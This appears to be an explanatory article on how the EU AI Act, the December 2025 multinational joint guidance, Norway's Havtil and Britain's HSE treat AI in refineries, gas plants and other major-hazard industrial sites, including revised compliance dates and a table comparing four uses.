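The amendment removed machinery, such as compressors, from most of the Act's high-risk provisions and required the Commission to write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery law. The draft guidelines date from May 2026, two months before this change.

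### Which plants count as critical infrastructure

The second route covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production and oil refining are not on the list. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft also requires the operator to be a "critical entity", a company that a national government has designated under a separate EU law. This route could therefore cover a gas terminal that supplies a national network, but it would not cover a refinery next door with the same AI.

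The European Commission's draft also defines safety more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure, which excludes optimisers. The draft counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water system as high-risk, but not a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently. Under the product route, it treats detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function.

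Some examples are hard to tell apart. McCann FitzGerald's list of high-risk examples includes an AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions on functions such as shutdown. The draft treats another grid anomaly detector as not high-risk because a human operator checks its findings. Gas suppliers with similar tools will struggle to predict which example applies to them.

### The dates now in force

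The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Route | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new machinery requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. Products that meet an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the Act, but a certificate to IEC 61508 does not give that presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard so far, on quality management for AI providers.

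A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of an AI model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Retraining on new data may count as a significant change. Plants that expect to retrain should ask their supplier before that date how it will decide whether retraining counts.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

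The guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies, from the United States and six other countries, deals with AI in industrial control much more directly than any of these laws. It is also entirely voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duties. Four of its recommendations bear directly on process plants:

1. **Add the AI's failures to the safety procedures.** Functional safety and incident response procedures should cover the new ways the plant can fail, including how to bypass or replace the AI.
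2. **Limit active control without a human in the loop.** The reasons are safety and the delays that AI can introduce.
3. **Keep a way back.** Every process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control.
4. **Push data out of the control network.** The earlier predictive maintenance example works this way.

The fourth suits AI that analyses and advises, but an AI that writes set points needs a connection into the control network. The NSA, one of the nine agencies, recommends a separate AI system only "where appropriate" (NSA, 2025). A plant using a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would instead have to restrict and monitor the return path into the control network.

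Under the guidance, plants should also require suppliers to disclose which products contain AI, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator disable it. Otherwise, a plant might receive AI in a routine equipment upgrade without reviewing the change.

### Norway and Britain

In May 2025 Havtil, Norway's ocean industry regulator, wrote to operators, rig owners and onshore petroleum facilities that its existing rules apply equally to AI, because they set goals without prescribing technology (*Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025). The operator of a Norwegian gas plant therefore cannot wait for a special AI regulation before assessing the risk. Havtil follows AI projects through frequent meetings with companies and suppliers, and supervises some directly, according to its *AI requires a holistic perspective*.

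The results have worried Havtil, which reports weak risk management, especially where the developers are specialists who know too little about major accidents. Three of its staff, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), argue that AI brings more uncertainty than other technologies and needs careful risk management throughout its life. DNV's report for Havtil raises the same concern about advisory software.

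Havtil has also taken enforcement action over automated drilling. In December 2025 it audited how Vår Energi assessed and qualified such operations, and in February 2026 it issued an order. Equinor extended the Novos drilling automation system to more facilities without completing its technical qualification. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* reports that the regulator called this a serious breach and set a deadline of 1 June 2026. Neither case shows how a regulator would treat an AI accident in a refinery, because drilling differs from processing and automated drilling need not involve a trained model. But the Equinor case suggests that success at one site will not excuse a company from qualifying the technology before using it at others.

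Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Its Health and Safety Executive applies general workplace safety law to AI. The regulator expects a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety, and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Major-hazard sites must also comply with the COMAH regulations, which Britain introduced to implement Seveso and kept after leaving the EU.

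### Where complying with one text can miss another

Under all these texts, people or companies remain responsible for what the AI does, and its novelty is no excuse. The texts differ in which functions they cover. The table applies them to four uses at a large refinery, where either the American rule or Seveso would apply, depending on the country.

| Use | Major-hazard law | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Joint guidance |
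|---|---|---|---|
| AI adjusts a set point by itself | Hazard analysis and change review | Unclear | Limit this |
| AI advises and an operator acts | The same, including effects on the operator | Probably not | Fits, if operators keep their skills |
| Camera model closes a feed valve | The same | Probably, if the product needs outside assessment | Limit this |
| Model predicts shutdown-valve failures from exported data | Change review if test intervals change | Possibly | Fits |

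A plant could follow the joint guidance closely, with an operator approving every set point, data sent only outwards and manual control available, and still break the American rule by not reviewing the change or training the affected staff. Letting an AI move valves without approval could be lawful if the plant had done all the required analysis, although the nine agencies would prefer a person in the loop.

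Compliance with the AI Act doesn't replace the plant's own study. A supplier can document how its model works in general, but it won't know that the vessel's operator also looks after tanker loading at night. The major-hazard laws make the plant responsible for finding that out. Those laws also apply during the AI Act's grace period. A model first sold in 2027 may be exempt from the high-risk duties for years, but the plant still has to assess the risk before using it and review later changes that could affect safety.
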